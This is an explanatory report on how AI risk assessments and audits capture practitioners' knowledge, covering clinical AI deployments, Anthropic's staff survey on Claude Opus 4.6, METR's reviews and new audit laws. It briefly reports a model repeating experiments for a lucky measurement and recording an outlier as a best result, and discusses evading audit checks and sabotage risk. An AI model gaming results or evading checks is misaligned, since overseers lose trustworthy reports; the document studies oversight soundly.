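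A narrower claim is much more convincing. A framework can direct an assessor to the workflow, but it can't contain the fact that English screeners pass images up a chain. Someone who knows this has to write it down. The braking system is a harder case, because engineers who believe a car contains no machine learning have no reason to start an AI assessment.

The study is based on what people said, and nobody watched them work. The security expert's braking story is second-hand, from interviews with other engineers. But the practitioners explained all these risks within an hour or two, without any special interview technique, so most of this knowledge was unrecorded, or withheld by companies that would not talk openly, rather than tacit. However, the study can't show that tacit knowledge of risk is rare, because conversation alone was unlikely to reveal it.

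### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Researchers at Google observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). The clinics were using a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and the team visited them regularly over eight months.

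Before the model arrived, nurses photographed patients' retinas and emailed the normal-looking images to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks. The answers usually took another week or two. Doctors tended to dismiss the nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said), so some nurses hoped that the model would also back up those readings.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes an earlier test in which the model did well on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. In the clinics, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had reasonably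 set a quality threshold to avoid wrong answers, but this meant the model gave no answer for the rejected images, however accurate it was on the rest.

The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed no disease, and sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. The software also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

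A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, for reasons including signs of disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. The model worked well on real patients, but its accuracy does not measure how many people made an extra journey because of a bad photograph.

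The nurses could easily have told a developer that the room was dark and the internet slow, but probably nobody could have predicted the rejection rate. It depended on both the model's threshold and the nurses' photographs, and the nurses had never used the model, while the developers had never worked in those rooms. An assessor would have needed a trial in the clinic, not just interviews with either group beforehand.

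Other researchers have started by studying the work and then asked what AI would suit it. At Duke University's hospital, staff had learned to ignore pop-up warnings about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how the hospital's researchers built a new system that alerted the rapid-response nurses, who then told the doctors. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) first examined how radiologists work in richer and poorer countries, then considered what support AI could offer. For air traffic control, a developer could start with the 633 tasks that Hall and colleagues analysed for the FAA in 2025, but would still need to see what controllers do once they have an AI assistant.

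### How an assessment constructs the impacts it measures

Even a well-informed assessor has to decide what to measure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that an impact assessment partly constructs the impacts it measures. An impact is the difference between a world with the project and a world without it. Nobody can observe both, so the people involved have to agree on a measurable proxy for the harm. An environmental assessment, for example, measures pollution in a river rather than illness among the people who drink from it. If the people harmed have no part in choosing the proxy, the assessment can easily leave their harm out.

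Their starkest example is an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, which the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility carried out with the company in 2018. The consultants found that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence, which they classed as an impact on the right to security. Metcalf and colleagues say the report did not mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

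Metcalf and colleagues do not use "constructed" to mean unreal. But every measurement involves choosing what to count, so their argument alone is not enough to tell a good measure from a bad one. That requires comparing the measure with what happened to people. In Thailand, accuracy on gradable images was a good measure of how well the model recognised disease but a poor measure of whether a patient got an answer that day. In the Canadian insurance assessment, the department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", then explained in its next answer that, in the worst case, the model would overlook someone who was owed a higher benefit. The rating might be fair for the average claim, but not for that person's claim.

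Metcalf and colleagues also call Canada's scored yes-or-no questionnaire a particularly shallow form of accountability, because departments did not have to explain how a system worked or show any expertise in the subject. The government has since answered part of this criticism by adding questions that require departments to describe the model and justify many of their ratings, but a department can still answer the new questions by repeating one paragraph. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want an outside body with the power to demand changes, and want affected communities and several kinds of experts to help define the impacts.

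### When the developer does not know the workplace

All these assessments concern systems with a known use. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, point out that an assessment made in advance has to rely on existing information, such as earlier uses and tests. Even that information can come from conditions unlike the actual work. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a prototype assistant for staff who handle a backlog of pay cases. The department knew exactly who would use the assistant, but the prototype was still running on synthetic data at the time of the assessment.

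The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task because it can't visit every workplace that will use the model, or even list them all before release. The same model may summarise patients' notes in a hospital, draft letters in a benefits office and check invoices somewhere else, so Question 8.2 on Canada's form, about the system's role in the decision, has no single answer. The hospital could answer it for its own use, but knows little about how the developer trained and tested the model.

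The developer could publish the conditions under which it tested the model, including those where the model did badly, such as blurred images or incomplete notes. The hospital could then compare them with its own conditions, run a trial and repeat the assessment whenever it changed the workflow. This would have helped in Thailand, where the difference between gradable images and ordinary ones was fairly easy to describe. It would help less with a habit that neither the developer nor the hospital had recognised as important.

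Developers also need information from the workplaces where their models are used. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. But organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to monitor them and inform the provider until at least December 2027, because that duty is among those postponed. Crabtree and colleagues also warn that monitoring under the Act concentrates on compliance, so a compliant system could still perform badly because of how a customer has arranged the work. A nurse who notices such a problem would probably report it to her clinic, which might tell the company that sold it the software. The developer of the underlying model will not hear about it unless that company passes the report on.

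## Staff judgement inside frontier developers' risk assessments

The people who write a developer's risk assessment can ask colleagues who use the model every day, though the developer may never hear from the clinics that use it. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff in February 2026, when its tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, and based its conclusion mainly on their answers.

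### How a laboratory differs from a control room

An AI engineer's working habits may stay useful for only months, while an air traffic controller's can last for decades. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code added to the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. One employee had gone about five months without writing any code. A description of how these engineers worked in 2024 would have had to be redone.

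The new routines have had little time to settle. The technical workers METR (2026) surveyed had programmed for 12 years on average but had used AI coding agents for only seven months. Nobody has supervised coding agents for most of a career, so newcomers cannot learn from people with that much experience, as apprentice controllers can.

Controllers also learn quickly that something has gone wrong, because an alert sounds or two aircraft pass too close. AI developers get plenty of similar feedback about ordinary faults. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot service and estimated that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them. But its risk reports are about catastrophes that have not happened. Staff can't know from experience what the weeks before one would look like, so an auditor has no outcomes to check their sense of danger against.

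AI agents make some of the work easier to capture. An engineer who directs an agent types her instructions, and the software can keep the whole session, whereas a controller who slides a strip across the desk leaves no record. Anthropic picked out 129 moments in such sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Collecting that many decisions in a control room would take a lot of filming and interviewing. Because the judge was also a Claude model, an auditor would want people to check some of its verdicts.

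A log records what an engineer typed, but not what she noticed and let pass or why she trusted a result. She may not have read all the code either, since human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model to fix the software that was testing it, and warns that teams under time pressure may accept changes they don't fully understand. If nobody understood a change, interviewers can't get that understanding from staff.

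Working with agents can also reduce what colleagues learn from each other. One Anthropic employee said that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster, but the colleague no longer hears about the problem. Staff on the London Underground gained much of this awareness by overhearing each other. A log of one person's session with an agent is a poor substitute because the others have no reason to read it.

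### From the threat to the sign-off

This part of Anthropic's February risk report covers the threat from AI that could do nearly everything people do to advance research. Such AI might speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI. Anthropic needed judgement at every step in getting from this threat to a decision about one model.

| Step | What Anthropic could measure | What someone had to judge |
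|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | Nothing directly | How likely it is; the company had no consensus on a figure |
| Testing the model | Scores on coding and research tasks | How many hours of expert work a score represents |
| Setting the threshold | Whether a score is above or below it | Where to put it |
| Interpreting saturated tests | That the model had passed most of them | Whether it could also do a researcher's whole job |
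| Signing off | Nothing new | Whether the evidence as a whole was good enough |

One test asks the model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic measures the speedup but estimates how long an expert would take to match it, putting a 300-fold improvement at about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Another set of tests uses small versions of real research projects. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on these, just above the threshold of 0.6, which Anthropic says it based on the judgement of the person who designed the tests.

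Experts can also change a threshold after seeing earlier results. In a trial on biological weapons risk, participants used a model to write a laboratory protocol for making a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, which made the warning harder to trigger. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds. If a stronger model brought the average between 1.8 and 4.5, the choice of threshold would determine whether it triggered the warning.

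A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates a capable one from a more capable one. Anthropic had designed its research tests to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. Passing them didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the job, because most of the tasks were short and had clear goals. Anthropic had some evidence that it couldn't. When Opus 4.6 had to build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed only 66 per cent of the harder checks, short of the 90 per cent threshold. It also failed many real tasks inside the company that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But no score could settle whether the model could do a researcher's job, so Anthropic asked its staff.

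A team at Anthropic called Takeoff Intel wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then made the decision. The survey was mainly for the officer. Anthropic had not set how many worrying answers would count against the model, although it expected that a model over the threshold would get many of them.

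### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (an L4 at Anthropic) within three months if engineers improved its scaffolding and tools. For earlier surveys, Anthropic had concentrated on the heaviest users among its staff. This time it included people in general research and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But, as the company acknowledged, people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

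Eleven of the sixteen said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that didn't seem to fit. Some doubted that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

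The system card describes these first answers and the follow-up. Anthropic's risk report from the same month gives only the result, in its table of evidence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic later told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question when contacted, because this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer.

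Someone who read only the risk report would have learned that sixteen people agreed, but not that nearly a third of them had at first disagreed. Anthropic disclosed the disagreement in the public system card, but it was lost when somebody summarised the card for the risk report.

The system card also called the case that the model had not reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was unclear how much margin remained. Anthropic responded by preparing a separate report on sabotage risk, which its policy required only for models over the threshold. The survey's weakness matters less because Anthropic took this precaution anyway.

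### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the risk report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic had privately given METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-up conversations. METR rated each problem as minor, significant or critical, and found none that were critical. A significant problem adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the main conclusion.

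METR considered the answer options a significant problem. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", yet Anthropic used the answers to support a finding of "very low" risk. The original review also treated the miscounted answer as significant. METR's updated review (2026) omits the miscount because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it recommends reading the original.

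METR called the survey's framing a minor problem. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level of safeguards, and its introduction described it to staff as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could reasonably take this as a hint about the expected answer, and would also know that a worrying answer could mean more work for the company.

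Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but METR had seen only summaries. Asking people to explain inconsistent answers is good interviewing, and it may well have uncovered real misunderstandings. But some of the eleven who said "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question, and nobody asked them. Correcting mistakes in only one direction makes the final count look more reassuring, even if every correction is right.

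METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately, given its earlier research on developers, and noted that the sample of sixteen was small. It criticised the argument around the survey because Anthropic had not explained why AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, and had considered only full automation. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast, even though every respondent could truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher.

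METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the risk report. Anthropic had sent it some of this evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR also relied on months of uneventful public use, which Anthropic could not have known about when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in May supports the conclusion, but doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

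The reviewers recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage. They also wanted neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. They suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

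### What fifteen answers can exclude

The fifteen people who answered "under 50 per cent" did not think the model would probably meet the threshold, but their answers don't distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent chance. Anthropic would have received the same answers if all fifteen had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not very low.

Adding respondents doesn't solve this, because fifteen forecasts of 40 per cent for the same event still average 40 per cent. The system card also describes the question as one about each respondent's own area of work. On that reading, fifteen answers of 40 per cent would mean Anthropic should expect the model to be able to replace a junior researcher in about six of the fifteen areas. If the areas were independent, the chance of it being able to do so in none of them would be 0.6^15, or about 0.05 per cent. The respondents may well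 have had much lower figures in mind, but they had no way to record them on the form.

The sample size also limits what can be concluded about how many other employees might disagree. Suppose Anthropic had chosen fifteen staff at random and none had dissented. If a share p of eligible staff would dissent, the chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − p)^15, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 18 per cent. Even a unanimous random sample would therefore have ruled out only dissent rates above about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

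| Random respondents, none dissenting | Dissent still possible among all staff |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 130 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

The real survey supports a weaker conclusion than this, because Anthropic did not choose people at random and reached zero dissenters only after the follow-up. Five of the sixteen, or 31 per cent, gave worrying answers at first. If the sixteen had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all staff who would initially give such answers would have run from about 11 to 59 per cent.

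Better answer options would probably have helped more than a bigger sample. If 300 people had all chosen "under 50 per cent", Anthropic would have learned that dissent was rare, but the model could still have had a 40 per cent chance of meeting the threshold. Anthropic would have learned more from 16 people who each gave a percentage and a reason. This is consistent with METR's rating of the options as the more serious problem.

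### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

METR's doubts about staff judgement come partly from a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The AI tools of the time slowed them down, but they thought the tools had sped them up. METR reports that the developers' estimates of AI's effect on task time were too optimistic by an average of 40 percentage points.

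That result no longer describes current AI, because newer models do speed developers up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study that found a speedup but had trouble measuring how large it was. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the real gain was probably larger than the measured gain. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret.

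The 2025 trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. They may be wrong by a different amount, or in the other direction, about newer tools. If staff still overrate AI, an answer of "unlikely" is more reassuring, because they would tend to overestimate what the model can do. But Anthropic had asked them to imagine the model after three months of scaffolding improvements, and people who know only the current set-up could easily underestimate how much those would help. On the code-speed test, a different scaffold more than doubled the model's best result.

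Early in 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their output. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and the value of the work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display adds little to the project. The median worker reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not.

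METR also looked more closely at the seven people who had reported at least ten times as much value on two or more questions. It could see some public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other accounts seemed doubtful. A fifth person did appear to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may also have overcorrected.

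METR's survey sample wasn't representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and most participants were paid. Most surveys find larger gains from AI than experiments do, but many of those experiments used older models. METR still considers surveys useful, and recommends that AI companies define the question more carefully and prioritise asking managers or productivity researchers over individual staff.

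The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report from using AI have risen quickly. Staff reported a gain of 50 per cent in an earlier survey. In the Opus 4.6 survey the median gain was 100 per cent, with individual answers from 30 to 700 per cent. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI. Better models probably account for some of this rise, but Anthropic also changed which staff it surveyed.

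Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the fourfold figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not published the question behind it. The figure could have two very different meanings: that employees did the tasks they use AI for four times faster, or that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. In the article's rough model, a fourfold gain in the second sense would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, assuming that research also depends on computing power and that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Anthropic treats a doubling as dramatic acceleration, so whether the company is close to its own danger level could depend on which meaning applies. The author guesses that the true gain in the second sense was only about 1.55 times.

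Anthropic has since explained that it asked about output on projects that people would have worked on anyway. It finds the overall claim plausible but thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, because respondents may not have considered the question carefully, and it cites METR's research on overestimates. A company can use such a figure as a sign that something is changing, but it would need better evidence to say how fast.

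### What the survey captured

The sixteen answers were predictions. Staff knew how Opus 4.6 behaved with the tools they had, but the question was about tools that did not yet exist. Answering it also required judgements such as what an entry-level researcher does, how much the scaffolding could improve, and how good a replacement would have to be. Two people with the same experience of the model could therefore give different answers, and the follow-up suggests that some did.

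The written comments captured more of what staff had learned. Staff reported that the model missed the effects of changes that no test covered, struggled to revise a plan when it received new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. This knowledge was unrecorded, and anyone could check it by giving the model such tasks. Staff also said that the model lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. That judgement may rest on tacit knowledge, which the word "taste" doesn't convey to someone who can't already tell an elegant solution from a clumsy one. None of this appeared in the number, in which someone who had watched the model fail for weeks counted the same as someone who had barely used it.

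For Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the survey with 18 people and didn't follow up with them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of being able to within three months. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, and described the results as consistent with the model not being a replacement. The results were also consistent with the model being a replacement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos: The System Card* that they needed to rule this out.

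Anthropic's main reason for its decision this time was that staff used Mythos Preview constantly and it did not seem close to replacing them. The decision did not rest on the survey. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and observing their work, and the company admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". That describes tacit knowledge better than anything in the February survey. But an officer with no special insight could say the same thing, so an auditor needs some way to test the judgement.

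Anthropic tried to convey the basis for its staff's judgement with examples. In one, an employee asked for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. These examples show an outsider what kind of failure the staff had in mind, but not how common such failures are, because someone found them by searching internal reports of problems, which would not include the model's successes.

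A stronger test would be to have staff write down which of the next fifty real research tasks they expect a model to fail. An auditor could then check whether their predictions were more accurate than a forecast based only on test scores. The Glasgow physicists had a similar reason to trust Chekhov after he correctly predicted that a change would spoil a measurement. If staff clearly beat the forecast, they know something that the tests don't measure, even if they can't explain it. If they do no better, their experience should count for less in the risk assessment. The auditor would have to repeat the test for each major release, because the model and its tools change every few months.

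## What auditors of frontier AI developers examine

METR could criticise the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had privately sent METR the questions. Another auditor might have seen only the published report. As of late 2026, few legal rules govern auditors' access, so what they examine depends mostly on what the developer agrees to show them.

### Four levels of assurance

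Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much of an audit relies on the developer's word. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it.

| Level and duration | What auditors take on trust | Documents, records and interviews | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Organisation chart, written statements, some internal information about one system; interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | Achievable, with early pilots done |
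| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents; interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
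| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Very little, such as that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Full access for several independent teams; short-notice inspections and interviews | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Auditors' access to models ranges from using several versions through an ordinary programming interface at AAL-1 to inspecting the internals of every model at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

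Suppose a release checklist requires a safety researcher to review every test result, but she has learned which tests tend to mislead and spends nearly all her time on those. At AAL-1, an auditor would learn that the checklist exists and who signs it. At AAL-2, he would see the signed checklists, which would look complete, and could ask her how she reviews results. She might tell him, unless she worried it sounded like a breach. At AAL-3, he could watch a release as it happened and see which results she opened, but he would still need a way to find out whether she was right to distrust those tests.

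Brundage and colleagues state that an AAL-1 audit can't detect gaps between documentation and actual practice. AAL-1, the minimum they recommend, would therefore miss most situated practice. The higher levels are mainly designed to rule out deception, so they are better at finding withheld knowledge than tacit knowledge. Tamper-evident logs could expose a secret training run, but they wouldn't show why an experienced researcher distrusts a test. An auditor at AAL-3 might come to understand why, but mostly from spending years with the developer.

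The proposed timetable could also cause auditors to miss changes in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose monitoring deployed systems continuously but examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, because they expect these to change slowly. Reporting lines may well change slowly, but engineers' working habits can change within months, so an auditor who interviewed them once a year could easily describe habits they had already dropped.

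### Fixed procedures and freedom to follow a lead

Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, so that auditors treat every company alike and others can check their work. They also recommend pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. They acknowledge that these aims compete with another, which is to let auditors choose their own methods and change an audit's scope as they learn, since important problems may become apparent only partway through.

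Auditors can capture tacit knowledge much better when they are free to change scope. Mackay couldn't have pre-registered her question about the Paris controllers' interrupted conversations, because it came from watching the controllers work. An automated procedure also needs records to work on, and tacit knowledge rarely appears in them. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that it is easy to "audit what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", and automation would probably make that mistake more tempting.

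Pre-registration becomes useful once the auditor has a claim to check, such as staff predictions of which tasks a model will fail. An audit could therefore begin with open-ended interviews and observation, and end with pre-registered tests. Nobody could reproduce the exploratory part exactly, because a different auditor would notice different things. But if the auditor logs each change of scope and the reason for it, a reviewer can at least see whether the change was made to follow a promising lead or to avoid an awkward one.

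### Auditors on the developer's payroll

An auditor employed by the developer has more time to learn its habits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent team that would check how the company manages risk and report directly to the board. Such teams are already standard in listed companies and financial firms.

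Gomez and colleagues sort an auditor's evidence into four categories. Structural information, such as organisation charts, shows how the company intends to govern itself, and procedural information shows how its controls are supposed to work. Technical information includes the models themselves and their logs. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which staff take the auditor through a process step by step. They write that operational information often contains "tacit organizational knowledge" and may reveal how teams bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure. Much of this knowledge is probably unrecorded rather than tacit. But without it, as they argue, an auditor can judge only whether a control is well designed, not whether people use it.

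In-house auditors can watch a safety process for years and see whether a promised correction lasts. They can also examine secrets that the company would not send to an outside firm. Outside auditors usually know less about the company's systems and safety culture, so they find it harder to tell whether a documented control works. But they may have seen how other developers do the same job, and can recognise when a practice that one laboratory considers normal is unusual elsewhere. At Zurich, the quality assurance staff knew about the long night breaks and tolerated them. Outside auditors would have had to discover the breaks first, but might have been more alarmed by them.

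People outside the company also have less reason to believe an employee's favourable verdict. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) stresses that outside assessments cannot replace internal safety processes. The Forum is an industry body, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the two positions are compatible.

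Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed design, in which an internal chief auditor runs the programme and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The chief auditor could tell the specialists where to look, but could also steer them away from problems. The paper compares designs in theory, so it can't show how well any of them would work at an AI developer.

### How METR reviewed a pilot risk report

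METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an outside review in unusual detail. METR began in August 2025 with a complete draft of Anthropic's report and soon received a draft of the company's internal review. It then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions on which METR's analysis would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that Anthropic had not withheld anything else its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

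A checklist like this is well suited to obtaining knowledge that a company might withhold, because the company would have to put a false statement in writing to hide it. It can also prompt a company to find out something it didn't know. Anthropic's first answer to an item about the model's training was reassuring. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the risk report.

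METR asked Anthropic for more detail on five subjects and got answers in writing and in calls with staff. One question was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy. The question is worth asking, but the answer would not cover concerns that employees didn't report because they distrusted the internal channel.

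The interviews were the weakest part of the review. METR wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten suitable employees had known that an answer was wrong, a single randomly chosen interviewee would have had a 10 per cent chance of being one of them, while a group of ten would have had about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. Volunteers are also not a random sample, and interviews meant to verify a checklist may not reveal what it left out.

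An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. More changed than the difference in totals, because some of the issues in the final version were new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems METR raised, so the public got a better risk report. But readers learn little about what was wrong with the drafts, and could easily overestimate how well the company reasons when nobody is checking. METR could help by publishing a list of resolved issues, without the confidential details.

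### What the law requires in late 2026

No law required METR's review. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now includes a commitment to outside testing in its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

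These evaluators must get deep access to the model, including its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The requirement covers model testing, not interviewing staff or watching them work. For the organisation itself, the Code relies on documents and internal responsibility. Gomez and colleagues explain that a company must assign someone to provide assurance about its risk management and report the results to its board, but that person can be an employee.

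California's SB 53 requires developers to provide documents, but not to give interviews or have an outsider present. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any". A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so.

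In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws regulate who may audit but do not require frontier developers to have an audit.

New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to have an independent compliance audit every year. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed this requirement, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. From 1 January 2027, when the amended act takes effect, large developers will have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. This too requires developers to produce documents, but does not require interviews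 or an on-site presence. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad rulemaking power under the act, so it may add detail later.

Illinois has gone further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for a compliance audit every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this requirement a first. The auditor will check compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could do much of this by comparing the developer's framework with its records. If the framework doesn't cover how staff decide which test results to trust, the company could comply fully and the audit would not examine those decisions. There is also a shortage of people to do the work, which Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an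 Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, describes as a job for a profession that does not exist yet.

### The case for a standard audit of documents

Lawmakers have sensible reasons to start with documents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Standard documents also make companies easier to compare. If every developer answers the same checklist, a regulator can notice when one can't confirm something that its competitors can. Interviewers who pursue different leads at different companies produce accounts that are much harder to compare.

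Reviewing documents is also cheaper. If a year at AAL-3 cost $3 million, the same money would pay for five to ten audits at AAL-1. Interviews and walkthroughs also take time from safety staff, who are often the people auditors most want to see and are hard for the company to spare.

A company can also contest a finding more easily if it rests on documents. It can show that the auditor misread a page, but it can do little to rebut the auditor's impression that the safety team was demoralised. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have set opportunities to correct factual errors and to put their objections on record.

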